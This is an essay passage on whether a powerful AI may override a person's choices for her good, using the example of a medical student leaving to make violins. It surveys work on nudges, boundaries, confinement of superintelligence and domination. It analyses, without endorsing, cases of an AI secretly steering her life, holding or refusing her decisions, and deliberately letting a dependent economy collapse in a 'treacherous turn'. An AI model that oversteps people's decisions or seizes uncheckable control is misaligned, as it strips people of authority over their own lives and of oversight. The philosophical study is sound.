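Deference can sound cold, as if an AI that left the student alone must not care much what happened to her. The worry is natural if love means wanting what is good for someone. Fedock and colleagues quote Frankfurt's view that love is centrally a disinterested concern for the existence and good of what is loved. Prinzing's loving AI would care about people in this way.

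Kyla Ebels-Duggan, an American philosopher, rejects this picture of love. Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, list her among several philosophers who separate love from seeking the loved person's good, partly because they worry about paternalism. In a 2008 paper, she argued that someone who loves a person shares that person's ends. He adopts her projects because they are hers, and he gives her authority over which ends are worth pursuing. He asks what she is trying to do and joins in, whereas a benefactor asks what would be best for her and arranges it.

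An AI that loved the student in this way would care a great deal about violins once she did. It would help her find seasoned maple, and it would tell her when her varnish was bad, because anyone who shares the aim of making good violins wants to know that. It could also say it doubted she would make a living, but it would not replace her aim with one of its own. On this view, caring about her and deferring to her are parts of the same attitude, so the AI need not balance them. Lustila's *A Minimalist Account of Love* reaches a similar conclusion from the work of the English philosopher Damaris Masham. For Masham, to love someone is to take pleasure in her existence as a separate being, and Lustila argues that such love leads us to acknowledge another person's authority over herself.

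The view gives less guidance when someone's ends are unclear. The student may want both to make violins and to repay her parents. An AI that shares both ends can help her think but cannot rank them for her. When she was nine, she had few settled ends for an AI to share. If she became so depressed that nothing seemed worth doing, an AI that shared her ends might do nothing.

Stern and Watts think that love must include care for a person's good, because people are vulnerable and depend on one another. They draw on Kierkegaard and on K. E. Løgstrup, a twentieth-century Danish thinker who held that whenever we deal with another person, we hold something of her life in our hands, and that we must use this power for her good. An AI would hold more of the student's life in its hands than any friend could. Ebels-Duggan could accept that the AI must look after the student when she cannot form ends,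 or when she is unconscious in the road. The disagreement with Stern and Watts is about cases where the student has ends that the AI thinks are bad for her.

Sharing her ends also protects her decisions better than it protects her causal independence. The secret benefactor could say that it shared her aim of selling violins. This would be a poor excuse if she wanted to sell them on their merits, but some people who want to succeed don't mind how it happens.

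### Predictable mistakes and coercion

Sarah Conly, an American philosopher, argues that we defend people's choices because we overrate how well they choose. Psychologists have found that people systematically misjudge risks, discount the future and put too much faith in their own plans. If a smoker wants a long and healthy life but will predictably keep smoking, stopping him serves his own aims. Conly therefore favours coercive laws, including a ban on cigarettes, where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. She wants the state to stop people from acting against the values they already have, without giving them new ones.

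Conly's answer to those who would rather inform people than force them is that information often fails the people who need it. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave new world?*, reviews the evidence on calorie labels, which seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on people with them. He also warns that bans can seriously harm people who benefit greatly from the banned thing while helping others only a little. An AI could avoid this by stopping only the people who were making a mistake. That would remove one of the best practical objections to Conly's view and make it more important to know whether there is an objection in principle.

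Feinberg would reply that a right to decide is not worth having if it covers only good decisions. The student keeps her authority over her career even if she is bad at predicting how careers will turn out, and the fact that people regularly make mistakes does not show who may correct them. Conly has in mind laws that citizens can debate and repeal, whereas an AI that blocked one student's form would be acting on its own opinion of her.

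The reply is stronger for some choices than for others. Smoking may defeat an aim that the smoker would readily state. But the student is partly deciding how much a steady income matters next to work she loves, and there may be no prior aim for her choice to defeat. If she does have one, such as clearing her debts within five years, the AI can ask whether she wants help sticking to it, including help she could not easily back out of. A binding arrangement that she asked for would respect her authority.

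An anti-paternalist still has to accept that if the AI defers to everyone who understands a choice and makes it freely, some people will ruin their health or careers when the AI could have stopped them.

### Nudges and choice engines

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who wrote *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler, looks for a way to reduce such losses without coercion. A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any. For example, an employer might enrol workers in a sensible pension plan and let them opt out. In *Brave new world?* he extends the idea to "choice engines", tools that use information about a person and her preferences to recommend what she should choose. A buyer might ask for a laptop that costs under $1,200 and weighs less than three pounds, and get a short list.

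Choice engines can correct errors that come from a lack of information or from bias, for instance towards the present. Sunstein imagines a car that costs $800 more today but saves $8,000 over ten years. A buyer who gives too little weight to the future may pass it up, and an engine could point this out. He also thinks that engines should adapt to the individual, because the same intervention can help one person and hurt another. On average people will pay something for reports on their home energy use, but some would pay not to receive them. In a large sample, the average person would pay about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks.

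An engine's design determines how far it respects a person's decision. Sunstein says that an engine need not be paternalistic if it only offers a menu. In his example of pension plans, he calls an engine moderately paternalistic if it puts up real obstacles, such as extra clicks and an "are you sure?", and highly paternalistic if it allows only the plan it rates best. An anti-paternalist can accept the menu and probably one "are you sure?", since it checks that the person knows what she is doing, but not ten, which would only wear her down.

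Defaults are harder to judge. A person who can opt out can still make the final decision, but Sunstein notes that people who lose from automatic enrolment may fail to opt out, perhaps through inertia. In those cases the designer has in effect decided for them. The anti-paternalist's best reply is that, besides being able to opt out, the student should know that the AI has arranged her options and why, and should be able to turn the arrangement off.

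In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that engines of this kind can correct biases while preserving autonomy and respecting dignity, though he warns that self-interested designers could use them to exploit people. Cosmos Institute objects even to a well-meant engine, because it must decide what counts as a bias. A buyer who turns down the economical car may be showing present bias, or may need the $800 this month. The student who leaves medicine may be giving too little thought to her future income, or may not care much about income. If the AI decides which explanation is right, it sets the standard by which it then corrects her. Sunstein can answer that the AI should ask her what she values. That may be enough for choosing a car, but she may not know what she values in a career until she has chosen one.

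Cosmos Institute also predicts that after years of good recommendations she would want whatever the engine recommended, and would have lost the judgement she needed to opt out. If that happened, she would have little ground to complain that her sovereignty had been violated, since she would have consulted the engine freely every time. The objection to this outcome comes instead from Mill's argument about exercising one's powers.

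That argument can itself lead to paternalism, as Sunstein points out in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*. Some people choose not to choose, and pay others to do it for them. Forcing them to decide for their own good overrides that choice. *Positive Alignment* makes a similar distinction between "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, and "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines or enforces those goals. An anti-paternalist who relies on sovereignty should let the student hand her pension, or even her choice of specialty, to the AI if she wants to. But one who relies on Mill's comparison with muscles has a reason to make her do the work, and so has to choose between her independence now and her capacity for it later.

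### When giving reasons is an intrusion

Anti-paternalists usually say the AI should persuade rather than compel. Groll, for example, thinks Bob's doctor may try to change Bob's mind. But Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even offering someone honest reasons can be paternalistic when it stems from distrust in her ability to recognise or weigh them herself, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers.

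Suppose the AI sends the student a study of craft incomes every morning in the week before the deadline. Each study is sound, and she is free to ignore them all. She could still reasonably feel that the AI doesn't trust her to consider money on her own.

Tsai's argument is awkward for an AI, because it would nearly always have grounds to distrust a person's reasoning. It will usually have seen considerations that she has missed and weigh them better. If it spoke whenever it could improve her reasoning, it would speak constantly. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the benefit of that inquiry. An AI that answers a question before she has begun to think about it may interfere in this way, giving her a better answer but taking away her chance to find one herself.

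An anti-paternalist can accept persuasion as long as it isn't against the person's will. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees with Tsai that offering someone reasons can be objectionable, but on the grounds that it goes against her will, whereas Tsai thinks it undermines the value of her life. This suggests that an AI can ask whether she wants its opinion and accept a no. If she hears the argument and still disagrees, the AI should stop trying to persuade her, as Yudkowsky would have Fred's human friends do.

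Silence can be wrong as well. If the AI has learned that her workshop's landlord is about to sell the building, it should tell her, because she could not have worked that out for herself and would obviously want to know. Its general view that she is too optimistic can wait until she asks. Even the question "Do you want my opinion?" can reveal disapproval, since she may guess that the AI would not ask if it approved. No wording entirely avoids this, but it would help if the AI also asked when it approved.

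### Uninformed, desperate and irreversible choices

A decision is final only if it is informed and voluntary, and a determined paternalist could exploit both conditions. The student will always know less than the AI, so if she had to know everything it knew before her choice counted, it could overrule her on any subject while claiming to be a soft paternalist. The standard therefore has to be one that an ordinary adult can meet. Bob met it by understanding the operation and its main risks and benefits, and he didn't have to weigh them as his doctor did. The student meets it if she knows that she will lose her place and roughly what violin makers earn. She may also decline to hear the AI's forecast of her life, and the choice is still hers if she does.

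Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes holding conversational AI to the duties of loyalty and care that lawyers and doctors owe their clients. Such an adviser might "gently challenge the user's impulses" and warn of risks, but it would not be a moral authority. Erickson would let it answer questions about vaping, for example, even though vaping is probably bad for the person asking. A doctor's duty to act in Bob's interests is similarly compatible with his right to refuse an operation, because the duty governs her advice and does not entitle her to operate.

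Now suppose the student files the form at four in the morning, after a patient has died on her ward. She may be able to make most decisions and still be in no state to make this one. The AI could hold the form overnight, as a soft paternalist would, and give her wish to leave weight without treating it as final, as it would with Carl's refusal. This need not insult her. Barclay argues in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making and Expressive Respect* that deciding on behalf of people with severe lifelong cognitive disabilities often expresses more respect for them than its critics suppose. The student's incapacity is brief, so the AI should return the decision to her when she wakes. It could also have asked her beforehand, when she was calm, what she would want it to do on a night like that. Groll thinks that if Carl had given instructions while competent, they would have bound his surrogate.

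An AI might take any decision of hers that it dislikes as a sign that she is in crisis. Groll points out that choosing badly cannot be all there is to incompetence, or there would be no difference between Bob and Carl. The evidence that she is in no state to decide therefore has to come from something other than her decision, such as two nights without sleep or being unable to say what withdrawing involves.

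A choice that the student cannot undo deserves more care, but it is still hers. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes Fatima, who loves loud concerts and keeps going to them after her doctors warn that without earplugs she may lose her hearing within a year. Feinberg thought that the graver and less reversible a risk is, the more voluntary a choice must be before others have to stand aside. This would justify the AI in taking longer over the student's withdrawal than over a change of timetable, and in suggesting a year's leave instead. It would not justify quietly filing for leave when she had asked to withdraw, or setting a standard of voluntariness that nobody could meet. If Fatima knows what she risks and has had time to think, she should be free to go to the concert.

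Mill made an exception for selling oneself into slavery, arguing that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be free to give up her freedom. The student would be making a similar choice if she asked the AI to make all her decisions from now on and to ignore her if she ever objects. The AI could agree to make her decisions, treating this as a standing instruction that she may cancel, but Mill would have it refuse to ignore her objections. Refusal is harder to justify on Feinberg's view, because a sovereign can give up sovereignty. His main ground for refusing her would be doubt that anyone could make such a choice voluntarily enough.

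## Keeping outcomes dependent on people's own choices

A benefactor that secretly gives a student money overrides none of her decisions, and she might even be glad of the help. People who still object do so because the help takes away her causal independence.

### The $250 gift

*Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes an AI that predicts a woman will make $999,750 if left alone. The AI wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250 and leaves. She works as she would have anyway and ends up with $1,000,000.

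The AI based its gift on what it foresaw she would earn, so its help was greater than it looks, though she earned 99.975% of the money herself. If it had foreseen that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives her a flat $1,000,000 and leaves any further earnings to her. The table adds a fixed gift of $250, which the AI would make whatever it foresaw.

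| She earns | Top-up to $1,000,000 | Flat gift of $1,000,000 | Fixed gift of $250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $250 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,250 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

In the bottom row, she receives $250 and ends up with a million under both the top-up and the fixed gift. They differ only in what would have happened if she had earned less. Under the top-up, each extra dollar she earns, up to a million, reduces the gift by a dollar, so her total stays the same, whereas with a fixed gift her total rises by a dollar. An AI that gives her a fixed million therefore controls her less than one that tops her up by $250. As Yudkowsky puts it, the first AI "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less".

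Readers of the essay saw a parallel with welfare payments. One wanted fixed rules for unemployment benefit rather than an official deciding how much money would be good for him. Another suggested an unconditional income for everyone, which works like the flat gift on a smaller scale.

One objection is that once the AI has handed over the $250 and gone, the woman's total seems to depend on her, since she will have only $250 if she stops working. Yudkowsky answers with Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take a closed box alone or also take a smaller, certain sum beside it. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it foresaw that the person would take the box alone. Yudkowsky would take only the box, because he thinks that if he were going to choose differently, the predictor would have foreseen that and acted differently. Likewise, if the woman were going to stop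 working, the AI would have foreseen it and given her more. Someone who rejects this reasoning about Newcomb's problem can reach the same conclusion about the woman by asking what the AI would have done if it had expected her to earn less.

Another reader correctly pointed out that much still depends on her even under the top-up. She can get rich by working or in idleness, and those are different lives. Causal independence is therefore always independence in some particular respect. The student's secret benefactor fixes her income but not the quality of her violins. If she took up the craft to make good violins, she has lost less than someone who took it up to see whether she could make a living from it.

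### Why results are not all that matters

Now suppose the AI gives her a flat million because it foresaw that she would earn $999,750 and wanted her to have exactly $1,999,750. It gives the same amount as the generous AI, and she ends up with the same total, but Yudkowsky thinks it has steered her. He sees that this is awkward, because it means a helper could do all the right things, with all the right results, and still wrong her because of how it reached its decision. It is also an odd preference for someone who takes only one box in Newcomb's problem because he cares about what works.

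He replies that it depends on the goal. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or an AI found the cure. But when the goal is a good life for a person, steering that life is part of what she wants. People can want things to be true of the world as well as certain experiences. Someone who wants a love affair, for example, wants a real partner, not a puppet that fools him. In the same way, a person may want to steer her life and not merely believe that she does, and an AI that cares about what she wants should respect this. He adds that an AI's way of deciding usually shows in what it does, since an AI that wasn't aiming at a round million would be very unlikely to give exactly $250.

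One reader proposed a simpler test, which is to ask what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less, and whether her results would have changed in proportion to her effort. This test is better because it doesn't depend on the AI's private reasoning. The AI that wanted her to have exactly $1,999,750 would have paid her more if she had been going to earn less, so it fails the test even though it paid the same amount as the generous AI.

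Yudkowsky's reply depends on what she wants, though, and many people would prefer a guaranteed million to the satisfaction of having earned it. Under his argument, an AI could still give such a person the top-up if she asked for it, but it should not assume that she wants it.

### Two dangers of help

Yudkowsky thinks help can weaken a person in two ways. It can be so strong that it removes the links between her choices and the outcomes she wants, as the top-up does. Or it can seem so reliable to her that she stops using her own strength. His example is children whose parents give them a hundred-million-dollar trust fund. The children could still do things, but some no longer have a strong enough reason to.

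The flat gift still lets a person's work increase her total, but it may weaken her motivation. With a million dollars in the bank, she may well stop trying to earn more, even though every dollar she earned would count. Under a secret top-up, she works as hard as ever without knowing that her work makes no difference to her total.

An AI might try to keep people working by pretending that it won't help and then helping in an emergency. Yudkowsky says that this trick did not go well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve. A superintelligence might deceive people better, but they would still be wrong about whether they were steering their own lives. The AI could also alter people so that they worked just as hard when help was available. Yudkowsky would rather change people's surroundings first, because altering people raises harder questions.

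### Stable rules in place of case-by-case help

His own proposal comes from law. Courts follow precedent, and the usual rationale is that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they can predict what a court will do. A judge doesn't need to find the best result in every case, because predictable law lets people improve their own futures.

An AI could help in a similar way, by giving people a world with better rules and then not intervening in individual cases. People would pray to anything that resembled a god, but nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because everyone knows that gravity has no exceptions. They learn how it works and build accordingly. Yudkowsky offers better rules as a minimum that any alternative should match, not necessarily as the best possible help.

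For the student, this might mean replacing an anonymous buyer with cheap workshops and two years' living costs, offered on published terms to anyone who takes up a craft. She would be much better off than most apprentices are now, but she would still have to make violins that somebody wanted.

Would people understand the rules? One reader doubted it. A rule against accidental death, say, depends on such complicated concepts that only an intelligent being could apply it, and people might find themselves living under the judgement of an alien mind. Yudkowsky answered that the process that produces the rules can be beyond human understanding as long as the rules are not. He thinks existing law does badly by this standard, since no one can know all of it, and suggested that a person should be able to read the whole of the law in a month, with eight hours' sleep a night. (As another reader told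 him, the economist Friedrich Hayek had made the case for predictable law long before.)

Fixed rules will also let some people fail. One reader wanted to be able to drop out of the game for a while, because people who find it too painful will despair. An income paid to everyone would allow this without making anyone's work pointless, whereas topping up low incomes to the same level would make work pointless for people who earn little. Suppose the student has this income, works for ten years and still makes violins that nobody wants to play. On this view, the AI should not secretly find her a buyer. It can tell her what is wrong with her varnish if she asks, because that helps her only by making her better at the work.

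### Boundaries and Markov blankets

Rules of this kind govern how an AI helps. Other writers have tried to define the part of the world where it should keep out. A cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a yard and a national border all separate the inside of a living system from its surroundings. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch defines such boundaries mathematically. He divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts. For the student, they would be roughly these:

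- the viscera (V), meaning what is inside her, including her thoughts and desires;
- the passive boundary (P), which her surroundings mainly control, such as what reaches her eyes and ears;
- the active boundary (A), which she mainly controls, such as her speech and movements;
- the environment (E), which is everything else, including the AI.

The two boundary parts together form a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that screens one part of a system from another, so that someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. Critch's blanket is "directed" because influence comes in through P and goes out through A. Real boundaries leak, and he measures the leaks in each direction:

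infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

The primes mark the next moment, and I(X ; Y | Z) is the conditional mutual information, which is how many bits of information about X someone who already knows Z gains by learning Y. Critch then combines the values over time, for instance by averaging them. If both combined values are zero, the boundary is perfect.

Suppose the AI tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, stimulates the student's brain directly to give her a love of violins. The coin predicts whether she will gain this taste, but nothing in her present thoughts or senses does, so the infiltration is one bit. If the AI instead tells her how the coin landed and she lets that decide her career, the influence comes in through her senses and the infiltration is zero. Exfiltration similarly distinguishes an AI that scans her brain from one that infers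 her thoughts from what she says.

The measure therefore misses how the AI took over the student's life. Ten years of well-timed recordings reached her through her ears, and the benefactor's purchases changed only her environment. In a later part of his series, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Critch writes that an AI should not interfere with a person's perceptions in a way that diminishes her ability to decide. But infiltration alone cannot distinguish interfering with her perceptions from telling her something.

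Some critics doubt that Markov blankets can describe living things. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* finds that work on the free energy principle, a theory of how living systems persist, wrongly treats a tool for statistical inference as a physical boundary. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, objects that a stable blanket does not fit organisms, because they continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski relayed Sam Eisenstat's argument that a blanket is a fixed set of variables, but he later accepted that the argument rested on an unnecessary assumption. A narrower point from the discussion of his post still stands, that one must know where an agent is before saying which variables make up its boundary.

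That may not be a problem for an AI that can already recognise people. It is harder to decide what a person's boundary should include. If the student's boundary is her skin, the secret benefactor didn't cross it. If it includes her workshop and her trade, the benefactor did cross it, but so does every customer who walks in.

### What boundaries are for

Critch wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Very different minds could agree on where a boundary lies, even if they agreed on little else, because causation and information mean the same to all of them. He also suggests, as speculation, that respect for boundaries tends to emerge wherever living systems have to get along. His human example is the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on people, which requires science, a powerful institution, to respect the autonomy of the individuals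 it studies.

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, builds the idea into a plan for safe AI that had about £50 million from the British government in 2024. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), he says he wants to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. His plan confines a superintelligence and accepts from it only plans for limited tasks that do not violate human boundaries. It doesn't require the AI to value people for their own sake.

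The protection is deliberately limited. According to the *«Boundaries/Membranes»* compilation, Dalrymple thinks it could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the blanket. He also agrees that people need things that boundaries don't cover, such as clean air and water. Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, makes a proposal whose name recalls the minimal state of political philosophy, which does little beyond protecting citizens from force and fraud. Neyman notes that Dalrymple and Eric Drexler were considering a very similar idea in 2022. An AI of this kind would leave the student alone with her violins but would not help her as a friend would.

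### Pseudokindness

An AI that does want to help people has to decide which dealings with them are acceptable. Paul Christiano proposed one answer in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares. He argued that humans care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, and that an AI might too. He used "kind" to mean respecting the preferences of weak agents that already exist. Soares called this "pseudokindness", because the ordinary word implies much more. Joe Carlsmith defends a related attitude, which he calls "niceness".

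Soares feared that granting people's wishes could ruin them if they gained power before wisdom. He observed that many teenagers have foolish philosophies and that some would commit to them permanently if they could. Another participant asked whether the worst case wasn't simply leaving the weaker creatures alone, since anyone afraid of granting their wishes badly could decline to give them any power or wisdom.

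One contribution to the discussion first approximates pseudokindness as strict non-intervention. The AI treats a person and her surroundings as a closed system, gives the system some resources and lets it run. Contact with the outside could corrupt her, but isolation is not safe either, because people can ruin themselves on their own. So the AI also has to work out which outside influences she could encounter without being corrupted.

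The order of these steps matters. An AI that begins with the student's preferences looks for ways to improve her life and counts each one it passes up as a loss. If it begins with non-intervention, it needs a reason for every contact and looks for options it can offer her without manipulation. It also gives her room to develop because she is already there, whether or not it likes the direction she is taking.

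What counts as corruption remains unclear. A good teacher may change a person far more than a swindler does, so the amount of change doesn't determine whether an influence is corrupting. Non-intervention also seems much better for adults than for babies, who would die without care.

### The surgical patient

Dalrymple himself raises the case of a surgeon who cuts through a patient's skin to remove a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon, even though the patient had agreed to the operation.

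Critch's answer relies on what he calls a decision rule, a function that predicts a living system's next internal state and actions from its present internal state and boundary. In his example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex's DNA crosses Bailey's boundary in accordance with Bailey's own decision rule, so it does not violate the boundary. The surgeon's blade is acceptable for the same reason.

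But a decision rule describes what someone does, whatever led her to do it. A patient who agrees to surgery because the surgeon lied about the tumour is still following her decision rule, but with false information. To exclude her case, the boundary view needs the familiar requirement that consent be informed and voluntary. It needs a further condition for an accident victim who arrives unconscious and has left no instructions, because she has made no decision to follow, yet almost everybody thinks the surgeon should operate.

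### The AI that runs the economy and then stops

A commenter on the boundaries compilation describes an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run their civilisation, and then stops maintaining the machines. People die because they can't support themselves. The AI has crossed nobody's boundary, but the commenter rightly calls this an "evil treacherous turn".

The reply there is that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, since a promise gives away part of oneself and others build their plans on it. This doesn't cover an AI that promised nothing, which might have been so useful for so long that nobody kept a farm going. People would have accepted each piece of help freely, and the AI would then just stop helping.

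Yudkowsky's proposal handles this better than boundaries do. The people in the story trusted help too much, which is a danger he warns about. A rule that people can plan around can't vanish overnight, so an AI that had let people come to depend on it would have to keep helping, or withdraw slowly enough for them to relearn what they had forgotten. Similarly, a landlord who has charged the student a low rent for years owes her some notice before raising it. Preserving someone's independence can therefore require the AI to keep helping, at least for a time.

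### Whether an AI that foresees everything can stay neutral

Suppose the student asks what a violin maker's life is like. The AI can give two honest answers, one that begins with the work and one that begins with the money. It foresees that she will leave medicine if it gives the first and stay if it gives the second, and it foresees what she will do if it says nothing. It therefore seems to choose her career whatever it does. *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* (2022) concludes that any choice people face will be predetermined if an AI understands them better than they understand themselves and can bring about whatever outcome it wants.

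The objection also applies to Yudkowsky's rules. An AI that picked a set of rules knowing how each person would fare under it might only be intervening in every case at once, in advance. One of his readers made this complaint, wanting fundamental choices rather than choices within a scheme the AI had devised. Boundaries face the same problem. In the dialogue with Dalrymple, Chris Lakin remarks that a person would no longer be sovereign from the point of view of anyone who could scan and simulate their brain. Dalrymple suggests that the AI should treat people as players in a cooperative game even if it can model them well enough that they look like part of the environment.

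An AI might also deliberately limit how well it predicts people, as one commenter on the 2022 post suggests. It would then be worse at warning them of dangers.

A better reply in the same discussion is that an AI can have slack, meaning that it leaves many outcomes unranked when they depend on what people decide. The commenter contrasts this with an AI that ranks every possible outcome against every other. If it were even a tiny bit better for a person to sip her water at 10:04:22 than at 10:04:25, that AI would arrange things so that she did. An AI with slack may know exactly which career will follow from each answer without preferring either career in a way that would give it a reason to choose one answer over the other. It then picks an answer on other grounds, such as which one better fits her question.

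Leaving two outcomes unranked differs from ranking them equal. Suppose the AI ranks medicine and violins exactly equal, then learns that she would get a small bursary if she stayed in medicine. Medicine with the bursary is better than medicine without it, so the AI must now rank it above violins, which gives the AI a reason to steer her. If the AI leaves the careers unranked, it can prefer medicine with the bursary to medicine without it and still have no preference between either of them and violins, so a small advantage like this doesn't lead it to manage her life.

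One can check for slack by reversing the forecast. Would the AI have given the same answer if it had expected that answer to keep her in medicine? If so, its forecast of her career played no part in what it said. The flat gift passes a similar test and the top-up fails it. (Whether the forecast alone takes anything away from her, when the AI does nothing with it, is a separate question.)

The student could still complain that the AI knew what its answer would do, and it did. But a music teacher may know that an honest opinion will end a pupil's hopes of a career, and we don't usually say that the teacher chose the pupil's career. It matters more that the teacher would have given the same opinion even if it would have encouraged the pupil. Anyone who thinks that knowingly causing an outcome amounts to choosing it will not accept this reply.

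An AI that leaves some outcomes unranked can end up with a worse outcome than it started with. For example, it could switch from medicine with the bursary to violins, and then to medicine without the bursary. Neither switch goes against its preferences, because it doesn't rank violins against either medicine option. It can avoid this problem by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up.

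The AI must still rank some outcomes for the student. If it foresaw that one of its honest answers would lead her to kill herself, it should give the other. So it needs a list of outcomes that it will act to prevent, and the longer the list, the less it leaves to her. The AI could also steer her by choosing its grounds for picking between honest answers with her future in mind. It would be safer for people to settle both the list and the grounds in advance, in rules that the AI applies to everyone and cannot adjust once it knows how they will affect her.

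## Freedom from a benevolent but more powerful AI

Fixed rules keep an AI out of the student's life only while the AI obeys them. If it could drop the rules whenever it liked, she would depend on its good character. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks this kind of dependence makes a person unfree even if nobody takes advantage of it. He calls his view republican, after the Roman republic.

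### The slave of a kind master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes slaves whose master means well and mostly leaves them alone, although he has the right to whip them whenever he likes. If freedom is the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of freedom, a conclusion some people find hard to accept. On the republican view, they are not free at all, because they do as they wish only with their master's permission.

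In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) reaches this conclusion by starting from a definition of interference. Someone interferes with a person's choice if he removes an option, replaces it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. He dominates the choice if he can interfere in it more or less at will. He dominates the person if this power extends to her basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in her society, such as where she lives and how she manages her own affairs.

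Leaving medical school is surely one of those choices. So an AI that runs the university's records and answers to nobody dominates the student even before she files anything, because she needs its permission to leave. This is true even if it intends to process every form she submits.

This can sound too demanding, since almost anyone could be harmed if enough people joined forces against them. Pettit replies by distinguishing an agent who already has power over someone from the possibility that such an agent might appear. His example is a café full of hostile racists. They dominate a person who walks in if each knows that the others would back him up. If they don't know this, there is only a danger that they will come to dominate the newcomer. People should worry about a danger in proportion to its likelihood, but being in someone's power is a further ground for complaint, however unlikely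 he is to use that power.

Freedom does not require total protection either. Under Pettit's "eyeball test," people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear the other's power to interfere or to defer because of it.

### Sparrow's argument about pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers ever got control, people would survive at their sufferance and might, with luck, become their pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that making such computers friendly would not improve people's status, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs the argument in numbered premises. Slightly rearranged, it runs:

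1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nothing dominates them.
3. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices at will, whether or not it does.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices at will.
5. Therefore, people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Someone who thinks freedom is only the absence of interference will reject premise 2. Most defenders of friendly AI would probably attack premise 4 instead, and Sparrow considers several ways they might do so. One is that a friendly AI might interfere only when that served people's interests, but he replies that a benevolent dictator does the same. Another is that it might ask people what they want and then carry it out, as an executive serves a legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage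 to reason", meaning that those who hold it must justify what they do, and the people affected must be able to stop them if the justification fails. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI.

Sparrow argues that even if designers guaranteed that an AI would never want to harm anyone, people would still be at its mercy, since it could harm them if it wanted to. He accepts that they would keep their freedom if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made the desire impossible. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and making an AI's motives permanent would also preserve any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

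He may concede too much here. An AI that cannot act against the student's interests could still refuse her form if it judged, correctly, that she would be better off in medicine. In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit calls it an exemplar of domination to impose one's own interpretation of another person's interests on them. The student lacks control over the interference, and a guarantee that she will benefit from it doesn't give her any.

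### Luck's comparison with God

Luck applies the same argument to God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God, so it seems to follow that people should want God not to exist. Luck expects this conclusion to trouble anyone who would welcome a good God, including people who don't believe in one.

Luck takes his conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne. This God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore good, because such a being would know the best thing to do and have no irrational motive to do anything else. Luck looks for a difference that would exempt God from the objection to a friendly AI, and finds none. God's goodness gives people no more control than an AI's friendliness does. If God consulted people before a flood, they still could not prevent it, and they could not look God in the eye as equals. Sparrow had also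 wondered whether a machine that could not form certain desires would be a real agent. But most people cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

So Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and rejects premise 1 instead. He thinks people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something can still step in when it should. He imagines two futures in which new technology corrupts humanity, which then decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In the first, the aliens die because the AI cannot act against human interests. The second is better because the AI can do so and stops the attack, even though it dominates people.

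Luck's other example is parenthood. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that children would lose adequate care and intimacy if their parents had no power to interfere with them arbitrarily, so parents should dominate them as little as possible rather than not at all. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children.

The story about the aliens supports less than it seems to, because the AI in it protects others from an attack. Even Mill would have allowed that, whereas the student harms nobody by making violins. The story still raises a difficulty for republicans, because any check that humanity could operate would also let humanity switch off the AI and attack. Republicans have to accept that risk, much as supporters of democracy accept that voters can choose badly.

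The comparison with God holds for power, since neither God nor the AI would be under human control. It is weaker as a reason to welcome the AI, because Swinburne's God is good by nature, while an AI would be friendly only if its makers had succeeded in making it so. People can also choose whether to build it. Someone could therefore hope that God exists and still oppose building a superintelligence. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

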